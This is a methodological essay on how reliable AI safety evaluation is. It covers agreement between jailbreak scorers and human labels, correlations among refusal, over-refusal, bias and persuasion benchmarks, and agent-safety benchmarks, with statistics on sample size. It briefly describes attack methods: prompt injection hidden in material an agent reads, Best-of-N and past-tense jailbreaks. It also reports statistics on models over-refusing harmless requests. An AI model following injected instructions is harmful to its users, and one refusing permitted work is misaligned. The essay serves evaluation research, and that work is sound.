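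Raw agreement can rise while kappa falls, even if the scorers don't change. Suppose two scorers each catch 90% of harmful responses and correctly pass 95% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If half of the responses are harmful, raw agreement is 0.86 and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are harmful, raw agreement rises to 0.90 and kappa falls to 0.23. Kappas from a safe model and an unsafe one are therefore not comparable, much as correlations from samples with different ranges are not.

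The low kappa is still informative. In the Llama 2 sample, a useless scorer that passed every response would have matched one of the two real scorers on 114 of the 120 responses, more often than the real scorers matched each other. Its kappa would be 0.

Zhou and colleagues report an even more extreme case in their main study. Of 2,691 responses from GPT-5.4 mini, one scorer flagged 5 as unsafe and the other flagged 19, and they had only one in common. Raw agreement was 99.2% and kappa was 0.081. The two unsafe rates, 0.2% and 0.7%, differ by half a percentage point, which would be within many tolerances. An evaluator could use either scorer to report this model's unsafe rate, but a person reviewing the flagged responses would read almost entirely different ones depending on the scorer.

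### Six scorers against human labels

Two scorers can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also compare their scores with human judgments. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six jailbreak scorers on two datasets that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, from four models. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, so it contains more borderline cases.

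JADES, which splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both. On JailbreakQR it matched the human verdict for 92.3% of responses, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT's scorer and 88.3% for HarmBench's. All three slightly under-counted successful jailbreaks. Based on Mu's percentages, people counted about 211 successes, JADES about 202, StrongREJECT about 200 and HarmBench about 198.

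On JailMeter-Eva the errors ran the other way. People counted 73 successes, and the published figures imply the following counts for three of the scorers:

| Scorer | Flagged | False alarms | Missed successes | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 0.86 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 15 | 8 | 0.80 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |

JailbreakBench's scorer gives a success rate of 25.8%, 3.6 points above the human rate, but 48 of its 330 verdicts are wrong. The rates are close because most of the false alarms and misses cancel out. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a scorer can match the reference success rate and still disagree with the reference on individual responses.

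Because the error changes direction, a constant can't correct JADES or StrongREJECT on both datasets. Adding a few points to their rates would make them more accurate on JailbreakQR but less accurate on JailMeter-Eva.

Mu ran five of the six scorers on the same Qwen model instead of the models their developers chose. This isolates the effect of the instructions and procedure, but the results may not hold for the scorers as released. JADES and JailbreakQR have the same creators, which could have favoured JADES on JailbreakQR. JADES's lead on JailMeter-Eva is more convincing because the developers of a rival scorer created JailMeter-Eva.

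Other comparisons with people don't settle whether scorers typically count too many responses as unsafe or too few. Zhou and colleagues had people label 185 responses. One of their two scorers flagged five more responses as unsafe than the people did, and the other flagged six more. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the opposite in a sample of 618 responses, most of which were difficult for their scorer. Their annotator counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated labels included only 402.

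### Scorers that miss nearly every success

Much larger errors can also go unnoticed. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, sent 900 jailbreak prompts to each of two models and had eight language models score the responses using identical instructions. The scorers had to label each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the percentage that each scorer labelled as compliance, which is the attack success rate. The last row is an estimate from a smaller sample that people labelled.

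| Scorer | Responses from Qwen 2.5 7B | Responses from Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0 | 19.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7 | 17.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8 | 18.2 |
| People | 27.1 | 28.2 |

On the Qwen responses, the highest success rate is about 25 times the lowest. On the Gemma responses, Llama 3.1 8B scored none as successes, and the highest rate is 22 times the lowest nonzero rate. Poor repeatability can't explain gaps this large. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the Qwen responses three times, the success rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%.

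Yet Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bin Safi's reference scorer, on 78.0% of the Gemma responses, with a kappa of 0.451. Most of that agreement comes from refusals, which make up 71.6% of the reference verdicts. The failure doesn't show in this kappa because it covers all four categories, and the two scorers agree on many refusals and evasions. When the verdicts are reduced to whether the jailbreak succeeded, raw agreement rises to 85.8% and kappa drops to exactly 0. Kappa is informative about attack success rates only if it is calculated on the verdicts used to compute those rates.

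The smaller scorers mostly moved successful jailbreaks into the evasion category. The instructions describe evasion as deflecting into fiction, a general overview or disclaimers, and many jailbreaks ask for the harmful content in one of these forms. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 26 of the fictional answers from Qwen 2.5 7B as successes. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B counted none of them as successes, while gpt-oss-20b counted all 26.

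Bin Safi recommends printing the number of responses in every category, which requires no extra work or human labels. A count of 180 evasions and no successes would be a good reason to read some of the evasions. The finding concerns general-purpose models that answer with a single word. It doesn't cover scorers trained for the task, such as HarmBench's, or instructions without an evasion category.

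### Comparisons that survive a change of scorer

Although the eight scorers give very different attack success rates, all of them give Qwen 2.5 7B a higher rate than Gemma 3 12B. The pilot by Zhou and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Replacing the Claude scorer with the Qwen scorer raised the unsafe rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. Unsafe answers were more common when the harmful part of the request was in Chinese, and that difference only moved from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

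There is a simple reason why differences can survive when levels don't. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of failures that it passes. If both are the same for two models, the last term cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the models shrinks by a constant factor but keeps its sign. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, true rates of 20% and 30% are measured as 20% and 27.5%. The order is preserved, but the gap is 7.5 points instead of 10.

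A very insensitive scorer can preserve the order of the models and still be useless. Llama 3.1 8B detected only 8 of the 152 Qwen responses that the reference counted as successes, a sensitivity of about 5%. At that sensitivity, a true difference of 20 points between two models would shrink to about one point, which is hard to detect even with 900 responses per model.

In the main study by Zhou and colleagues, changing the scorer moved the differences between conditions by at most 1.1 points, and none changed sign. These small shifts were still enough to change which differences were statistically significant. After correction for multiple tests, none of the four main differences in refusal was significant with the Claude scorer, but two were with the Qwen scorer.

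Graders outside safety can also rank systems in a similar order but give them different marks. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three language models grade nine AI systems on 178 real requests from scientists, on a scale from 0 to 10. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no shared order to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.955, but the graders' average marks were 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38. Two graders put two systems above 8, the mark at which a scientist would accept the work with minor edits, and the third put none above it.

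### When a scorer errs more on some models

K-Bench also contains a clear exception, since its graders disagreed about which system came first. The strictest grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was itself one of the nine systems. It scored its own responses about 0.2 points below the average of the other two graders, but scored Claude Opus 5's about 1.8 points below. It ranked itself first, while both other graders ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Kendall's W changes little when two adjacent systems swap places, even if the swap changes which system ranks first.

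Unequal errors can easily reverse the order of two models. Suppose the scorer's sensitivity is 80% for the model with a true rate of 20%, but only 40% for the model with a true rate of 30%, perhaps because the second tends to answer in story form. By the formula, the observed rates are then 20% and 15.5%, so the less safe model looks safer. Correcting both rates with one shared estimate of the scorer's errors doesn't solve this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that such a correction can introduce a systematic error when the scorer's accuracy differs between the models.

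Unequal errors appear to be common. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared successive versions of AI agents while keeping each scorer fixed. The scorer's errors differed detectably between the two versions in 32 of 60 comparisons. If the errors had been alike, only about 1% of comparisons would have shown such a difference. The measured change between versions was off by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 at worst, so a developer who delays a release over a 3-point rise could not rely on such a comparison.

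Jailbreak scorers have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 study with 6,642 human labels, found that HarmBench's scorer correctly judged 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain harmful requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The study used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would score 50%. These figures are far below the 88.3% that Mu reports for the same scorer, mainly because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's scorer had already flagged. They are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary responses, but the gap between the two models is a reason not to compare them with this scorer.

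The errors also vary with the attack. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt and keeps the response most likely to count as harmful, so it tends to collect false alarms. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add back successes that the scorer missed, so the corrected order is also uncertain.

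Even the unanimous order in Bin Safi's table may be wrong. The human estimates put Gemma 3 12B slightly above Qwen 2.5 7B, at 28.2% and 27.1%, but their 95% intervals (19% to 41% and 22% to 32%) are too wide to establish which model is less safe. At least one scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, made unequal errors on the two models. When the jailbreak put the request in the past tense, it recognised 40 of the 45 reference successes from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 33 of the 63 from Gemma 3 12B. If all eight scorers share this kind of error, they could agree on the wrong order.

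A researcher who wants to rank models with a single scorer therefore needs human labels for responses from each model, including some that the scorer passed. Small samples reveal only large differences in accuracy. With 50 human-confirmed successes per model, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

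## Fifty-six benchmarks compared by rank correlation

Limits of agreement require two scores in the same unit, and many safety tests don't share one. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine published tests of how well language models persuade. One records how many dollars a model talks a simulated person into donating. Another records how far a simulated person's intention to eat less meat moves on a scale from −6 to 6. Subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless, so the researchers compared how the tests rank the same fifteen models. Correlation is the right measure for this, and psychologists have long used it the same way.

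### Convergent and discriminant validity

Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so psychologists have no true value to check an anxiety test against. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed judging such tests by how they correlate with one another. Tests of the same property should correlate strongly even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and more strongly than tests of different properties do (discriminant validity). Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of harm categories follows the same logic.

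Suppose psychologists measure anxiety and sociability, each with a questionnaire and with an observer's ratings. The two anxiety measures should correlate more strongly than the two questionnaires do. If the questionnaires correlate more strongly instead, their scores may reflect how people fill in questionnaires more than how anxious or sociable they are.

That correlation ignores units is an advantage here, because Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers measure the same property even though their readings differ.

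Random error lowers every correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by √(r_a × r_b), where r_a and r_b are the reliabilities of the two tests. A test's reliability is how well it correlates with itself when repeated or split in half. Eight of the nine persuasion tests had reliabilities of at least 0.82. Their average Spearman correlation with one another was 0.25, and the correction raised it to 0.29, far below the 0.7 that Dementaviciute and colleagues use as a reference for two measures of one property. Random error therefore can't explain the disagreement, and the tests can't all be measuring a single ability to persuade. The tests disagree partly because some models refuse the manipulative tasks. Leaving out refused or empty attempts raised the average to 0.34.

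### Refusal and over-refusal in 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models on at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark, and labelled each benchmark "reasoning", "refusal" or "bias", for example, according to what its creators said it measured. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which formatting mistakes distorted the ranking. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models.

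Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated fairly consistently with each other. For safety benchmarks with the same label, the average correlation was 0.29 lower. Many correlations were close to zero or negative among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks, and among tests in which a model must recognise unsafe text. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 newer ones, so old models don't explain it.

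The refusal group contains ten sets of scores, including HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the unsafe questions from XSTest. One of the ten is a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench with two options per question. The models' ranking on this version correlates at 0.50 with their ranking on puzzles from the American law school admission test.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42. Higher scores are better on both, so the negative sign means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If both benchmarks reported plain refusal rates, the sign would be positive. The correlation was weaker among newer models (−0.30) than older ones (−0.51). The negative correlation is good evidence of discriminant validity, because researchers created over-refusal tests to detect a fault that refusal tests miss.

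Correlation can also show that a benchmark's label is misleading. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), which a mean difference could not have shown.

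### A test on individual questions

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even if different abilities lie behind the scores. Desai and colleagues therefore also analysed answers to individual questions, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a trait θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct response at

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

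For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the responses and predicted them in two ways, once giving each model a single trait for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate trait for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If separate traits predict much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

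| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

The results mostly support the rank correlations, but the last figure may be too high. A single trait can only raise a model's chances on both benchmarks or lower them on both, but a strong tendency to refuse improves results on harmful requests and worsens them on harmless ones. The researchers reversed the scoring of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem when comparing them with capability tests. They don't describe doing the same for refusal and over-refusal, so part of the gain may come from the direction of scoring.

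The two methods also give different results for the multiple-choice SG-Bench and the law school puzzles. The two tests have a rank correlation of 0.50, but using separate traits for them improved the predictions by 0.030, more than for a typical pair of refusal benchmarks. The correlation therefore probably overstates how much the tests have in common.

### What a shared scorer does to a correlation

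Campbell and Fiske's warning about questionnaires also applies to benchmarks. Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared label or a shared format better predicted how strongly any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate. The formats were multiple choice, free text matched to a reference answer, and free text graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When the researchers grouped the formats into just two categories, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for label fell to −0.058.

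The second result is weaker than it looks because a language model graded nine of the ten refusal scores but none of the reasoning or comprehension scores. "Graded by a language model" is therefore almost the same category as "refusal", and the analysis can hardly separate their effects. The three-way comparison has a milder version of the same problem. The multiple-choice SG-Bench provides better evidence, since it ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. Similarly, the correlation between gender and racial bias scores from the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks.

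A shared scorer could raise the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose the variance of models' scores on each benchmark has three equal parts: real differences between models, errors the scorer makes on particular models, and everything else. If the benchmarks use different scorers with unrelated errors, they have only the real differences in common, and the expected correlation is 1/3. If they share a scorer whose errors carry over from one benchmark to the other, they have two of the three parts in common, and the expected correlation doubles to 2/3 even though the real differences between models haven't changed.

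Limits of agreement don't solve this problem. In the example, subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared errors, so the limits would be about 30% narrower.

Desai and colleagues checked whether their results depended on one scorer. Four of the benchmarks used Qwen3-30B as a judge, so the researchers rescored the same responses with Llama 3.3 70B. The correlation between refusal and over-refusal changed from −0.42 to −0.48, and the effect of format was essentially the same. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, although the two judges could share errors.

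A low correlation is just as ambiguous. It can arise because the models in the sample are too similar, as with the flow meters, because one benchmark is noisy, or because the property itself has several parts. Doctors add up five signs to get a newborn's Apgar score, and the signs need not correlate for the total to be useful. Desai and colleagues therefore don't treat weak correlations as proof that safety benchmarks are badly made. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results for privacy and hate suggest that two refusal benchmarks might cover different harms and both be valid.

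### How correlation came to be called agreement

Researchers began using correlation in safety evaluation partly to criticise benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on capability tests into one score, based on the direction in which the results vary most, and checked how closely safety benchmarks follow it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, reports a high correlation for around half of the benchmarks. A developer could use such a benchmark to present a more capable model as progress in safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

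The newer data support a more limited version of this claim. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other kinds of safety, but the average difference in correlation was only 0.04. Benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions.

Developers of new benchmarks use correlation for the opposite purpose, to show that their benchmark is sound. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, named the practice "benchmark agreement testing" and defined agreement as a correlation of ranks or scores. They examined dozens of general benchmarks and found that the result depends heavily on choices that researchers rarely justify:

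- **The reference benchmark.** AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both are supposed to measure similar abilities. (Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.)
- **The models.** Depending on how many models they included, the correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. It was generally lower among models close together in the ranking.
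- **The statistic.** Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same data. By the paper's fitted line, a typical pair with a Kendall correlation of 0.70 has a Pearson correlation of 0.81, so it would fail a threshold of 0.8 on one measure and pass on the other.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining several reference benchmarks, choosing at least ten models at random, and reporting results separately for groups of closely ranked models. Together with their rule for judging the result, these steps reduced the standard deviation of the correlations from 0.31 to 0.10.

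The rule for agreement is less convincing. A benchmark agrees with the reference if its correlation with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. If correlations followed a normal distribution, about 84% of benchmarks would pass, even if the average correlation were weak. The paper does warn that high agreement doesn't mean two benchmarks measure the same qualities.

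Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) use the word even more specifically in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, which looks for small sets of prompts that could stand in for six full safety benchmarks. They define "Agreement" as the Spearman correlation between the rankings from the small set and the whole benchmark. Choosing each prompt according to a model's earlier responses gave correlations above 0.90 with at least 80% fewer prompts, wherever a correlation that high was attainable. On AIR-Bench the reduction reached 99.9%, leaving fewer than ten of its 5,694 prompts.

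This is an impressive saving for anyone who needs a ranking, but benchmarks can meet the definition and still give very different scores. Suppose every model refuses the same 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 harmful requests, and they differ only on the other 100. A researcher who keeps only those 100 gets the same ranking. But a model that complies with 30 of them has an attack success rate of 3% on the full benchmark and 30% on the short one, so it would pass a 5% limit only on the full version.

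Spagliardi and colleagues could also test whether scores from their short versions can replace the full scores. Their main method estimates each AI model's underlying trait, which has no natural unit, so a rank correlation is a reasonable first check. But the fitted item response model also predicts the chance of a safe response to every prompt in the benchmark. Averaging those predictions gives an estimated full score, and limits of agreement could show how far the estimates are from the actual scores.

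### One dominant component, conflicting rankings

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that a single component explained 95.25% of the variance in scores across 23 tasks and 10 models. The audit interprets this component as one general scale from weak to strong models. Yet two pairs of very similar tasks ranked the models quite differently. The Kendall correlation was 0.29 between the two tasks on rating the severity of software flaws and 0.24 between the two on identifying attackers, which means that roughly 16 and 17 of the 45 pairs of models, respectively, changed order.

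The likely explanation is how the researchers prepared the data. They standardised the columns of a table that had a row for each task and a column for each model. This removes differences between models' average scores but keeps differences between tasks. If ten models all scored around 5% on one task, 50% on another and 90% on a third, with small random variations, one component would explain nearly all the variance, because tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the others. Yet the rankings of the models would be random. The 95% may therefore mostly measure how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

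The two severity tasks also use different units. CTI-Bench reports the average error in points, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage, 100 × (1 − error/7.7), with a minimum of zero, so an average error of 1.1 points becomes about 86%. This conversion makes higher scores better but does not reorder the models, so rank correlation is a sensible choice. Conflict is more likely to come from how the benchmarks treat unreadable answers. AthenaBench leaves them out, and counting them as maximally wrong lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points.

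Both correlations are also very uncertain. For two unrelated rankings of ten models, Kendall's correlation has a standard error of about 0.25, so neither 0.29 nor 0.24 is clearly different from zero.

### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of correlation can argue that most benchmark users only want to know which model is better. This defence works well for a buyer choosing between several models, if their scores are well separated and the benchmarks were compared on similar models. The same goes for a researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes models safer relative to others.

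The defence fails when someone applies a threshold, as with the 5% limit that five models passed on OR-Bench and none passed on FalseReject-Test. Desai and colleagues found another case of matching order but different scores when, as a quality check, they compared their results with those that Stanford's HELM project had published for the same benchmarks. On four free-text benchmarks, both sources put the three shared models in the same order, apart from one tie, but the scores typically differed by about 11 percentage points. With only three models, two random rankings would match one time in six. They expected the scores to differ because they had used different settings from HELM's, and they sensibly reported the size of the errors as well as the correlations.

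Rankings are also unreliable when models are nearly tied. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of 1,000 prompts. Only 50 scores are possible in that range, so some models must have tied, and a single response can change the order of others. Item response theory can separate some of these models by giving more weight to informative prompts, but it can't remove the uncertainty.

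The persuasion tests had a similar problem with strong models. Their average correlation was 0.35 among the ten locally run models, but 0.00 among the five frontier models. Most of the tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom but ranked the rest differently. A regulator is likely to care most about the frontier models, and the correlation across all fifteen models is a poor guide to how closely the tests' rankings of those five match.

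Pooled averages can also produce misleading rankings. The test of persuading someone to eat less meat uses two simulated people, and the model rankings for the two correlate at −0.30. The pooled score is fairly reliable, at 0.82, but a buyer whose customers resemble only one of these people could easily choose the wrong model using it.

Pooling is worse when the percentages have different denominators. In one task in the cybersecurity audit, Google's Gemma 4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were right, so it scored 100% under the benchmark's own method, which counts only readable answers, but it would score 0.2% if all 1,000 questions counted. Averaging that 100% with scores from tasks that count every question would wrongly raise the model's rank.

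### Limits of agreement from the released scores

The main analyses by Desai and colleagues all compare rankings, so they don't show whether a model's refusal rate on HarmBench is within 5 points of its rate on SORRY-Bench. But the researchers have released the models' responses and scores for every question, so anyone can calculate the mean difference and limits of agreement for any two refusal benchmarks.

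The larger sample would allow much more precise estimates of the limits of agreement. In the over-refusal data from *FalseReject*, refusal rates for eight models averaged 5.9 points higher on XSTest than on OR-Bench, with limits of agreement of −4.2 and 16.0 points. Each limit has a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5 points either way. With 53 models and the same spread of differences, the interval would shrink to about 2.5 points either way. That assumes the models are independent, but many belong to the same families, so the real interval would be wider. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole model families when calculating confidence intervals for their correlations, and the same method would work for the limits.

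The limits would apply to the benchmarks as these researchers ran them. They cut off responses to refusal and over-refusal prompts after 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, so a model that gives a warning first and harmful details later could look safer than it would in a longer test.

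## Agent-safety benchmarks compared on seven models, then eighteen

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. Comparisons of agent-safety benchmarks tend to rely on few shared models, partly because some models can't complete the tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 to find out whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one score in place of another. Two of the benchmarks seemed to rank the first seven models in roughly opposite orders, but this pattern disappeared when the comparison included eighteen models.

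### Four tests of different behaviour

In R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test for prompt injection by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads while working and recording whether the agent follows them. In AgentHarm, a user asks for a harmful task with several steps, and the score depends on how much of it the agent completes.

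A model could be good at spotting danger in someone else's records and still carry out a harmful request, so Wang and colleagues did not expect the four benchmarks to agree. They point out that disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. They did expect InjecAgent and AgentDojo to agree, since both test prompt injection, but AgentDojo covered only five models.

The two scores behind the apparent trade-off both run from 0 to 1, with higher values safer. R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly labels as safe. AgentHarm safety is 1 minus the average share of the grading criteria that the agent met on each harmful task. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest AgentHarm safety of the eighteen models, 0.89, and the lowest R-Judge specificity, 0.04, because it labelled nearly every harmless record unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may be high partly because the model is weak,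 since an agent that tries a harmful task and fails counts as safe.

The correlation also depends on which R-Judge statistic is used. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that always answered "unsafe" would have an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Across the eighteen models, AgentHarm safety has a Spearman correlation of +0.02 with R-Judge specificity but −0.29 with R-Judge F1.

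InjecAgent's scores depend on how one counts invalid responses. Only 116 of Llama 3.1 8B's 300 responses were valid, and the model resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 12% if every invalid response counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe.

### What a correlation from seven models can show

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 on seven models. The statistician Ronald Fisher's approximation gives a confidence interval for a correlation r from n independent models. It first converts r to

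z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For −0.64, z is −0.758. With seven models the standard error is 0.5, so the 95% interval for z runs from −1.738 to 0.222. Converting both ends back to correlations gives −0.94 to 0.22. The seven models were therefore compatible with an almost perfect reversal of the ranking, with no relation at all, and with a weak positive one.

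With eighteen models, the standard error falls to 0.258, and the interval around +0.02 runs from −0.45 to 0.48. Fisher derived the formula for Pearson correlations, and the intervals for Spearman correlations should be slightly wider. The larger sample rules out a strong trade-off but not a moderate relation in either direction. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on either side of zero would take about 97 models.

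Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their eighteen models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, although the correlation for all eighteen was almost zero. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would reach 0.5 about as often. Three benchmarks make three pairs, so if all the rankings were unrelated, at least one pair would reach 0.5 roughly 58% of the time. A researcher who looks through several correlations and reports the most striking one will often report a trade-off that doesn't exist.

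More prompts would have done little to reduce the uncertainty, which is about how other models would rank. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the records in R-Judge and the tasks in AgentHarm, the resulting model rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. Each benchmark ranked these models consistently, at least within a single run.

Fisher's interval can also be too narrow. On the first nine models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The formula gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.97, but the correlation on twenty models was 0.16. The formula assumes that the models are an independent random sample and that nobody picked the correlation for being large. Neither assumption is safe when researchers start with whichever models are easiest to run.

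### Limits of agreement from few models

Limits of agreement, like correlations, are imprecise when the sample is small. For seven models, the 95% margin of error on each limit is 1.6 times the standard deviation of the differences, using the standard error formula from the peak flow study and a multiplier from the t distribution. The table compares this with larger samples. Its last column gives the multiplier for a prediction interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the difference for one new model.

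| Models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0 | Margin on each limit, in standard deviations | Multiplier for one new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | ±0.75 | ±1.60 | 2.62 |
| 18 | ±0.47 | ±0.86 | 2.17 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.34 | 1.99 |
| 200 | ±0.14 | ±0.24 | 1.98 |

The limits of agreement are only 1.96 standard deviations from the mean difference, so a margin of error of 1.6 standard deviations makes them very imprecise. If the differences between two benchmarks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the upper limit from seven models would be 19.6 points, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 36, which is too wide to test against a tolerance of 10 points.

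Across the eighteen models in the published results, R-Judge specificity minus AgentHarm safety has a mean of only 6 percentage points, but the differences vary widely between models. Their standard deviation is 37 points, and the limits of agreement are −66 and 77, each with a margin of about 31 points. Even allowing for those margins, the limits are wider than any reasonable tolerance. The two scores share only a scale from 0 to 1, so the calculation tests whether anyone could treat them as one safety score, which is the use that Wang and colleagues examine.

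Small samples also make the limits too narrow on average. *To tolerate or to agree*, a tutorial on comparing clinical methods, explains that Bland and Altman's interval was meant as a prediction interval but doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimated mean and standard deviation. With seven models, limits at 1.96 standard deviations would contain about 88% of new differences on average instead of 95%. A multiplier of 2.62 corrects this.

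The usual margins are approximate. Carkeet (2015), in *Exact Parametric Confidence Intervals for Bland-Altman Limits of Agreement*, calculated exact ones, assuming only that the differences are normally distributed. For the 17 people in the peak flow study, Bland and Altman's approximation puts the upper limit between 39.8 and 108.0 l/min, while the exact interval is 48.9 to 120.0. The exact interval extends further outwards because a small sample can easily underestimate the standard deviation by a large factor. For seven models, the exact method puts the upper limit between about 1.0 and 4.6 standard deviations above the mean difference, compared with 0.4 and 3.6 by the approximation.

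The approximation's errors mostly make two methods seem to agree more closely than they do, so someone relying on it would too often conclude that they agree closely enough. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, simulated 10,000 studies with ten subjects each. The true upper limit was above the approximate interval in 7.4% of them and almost never below it, when each should happen 2.5% of the time. Exact intervals are therefore better for comparing safety benchmarks, since most such comparisons include fewer than 50 models.

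### How many subjects clinical researchers use

In *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, Bland recommends 100 subjects and calls 200 even better. He calculates that with 12 subjects, the margin of error on each limit of agreement is about one standard deviation. Shieh's requirement is similar to Bland's larger figure. With 183 subjects, the interval is half a standard deviation wide on average, a margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation either way. A 90% chance of an interval that narrow requires 207 subjects.

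Most clinical studies are smaller. Han, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive study of samples sizes used in agreement studies*, reviewed 82 studies, 41 of which used limits of agreement. Those 41 had a median of 65 subjects. Only a third of all 82 studies justified their sample size. Han and colleagues cite rules of thumb ranging from 32 to 100 subjects, but they prefer to calculate the sample size for each study.

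*Validation of the Posture Analyzing and Virtual Reconstruction (PAViR) System*, a recent example, tested a camera system for measuring leg alignment. The researchers expected the differences to have a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees and wanted to estimate each limit of agreement to within 0.2 degrees, so they needed at least 54 people.

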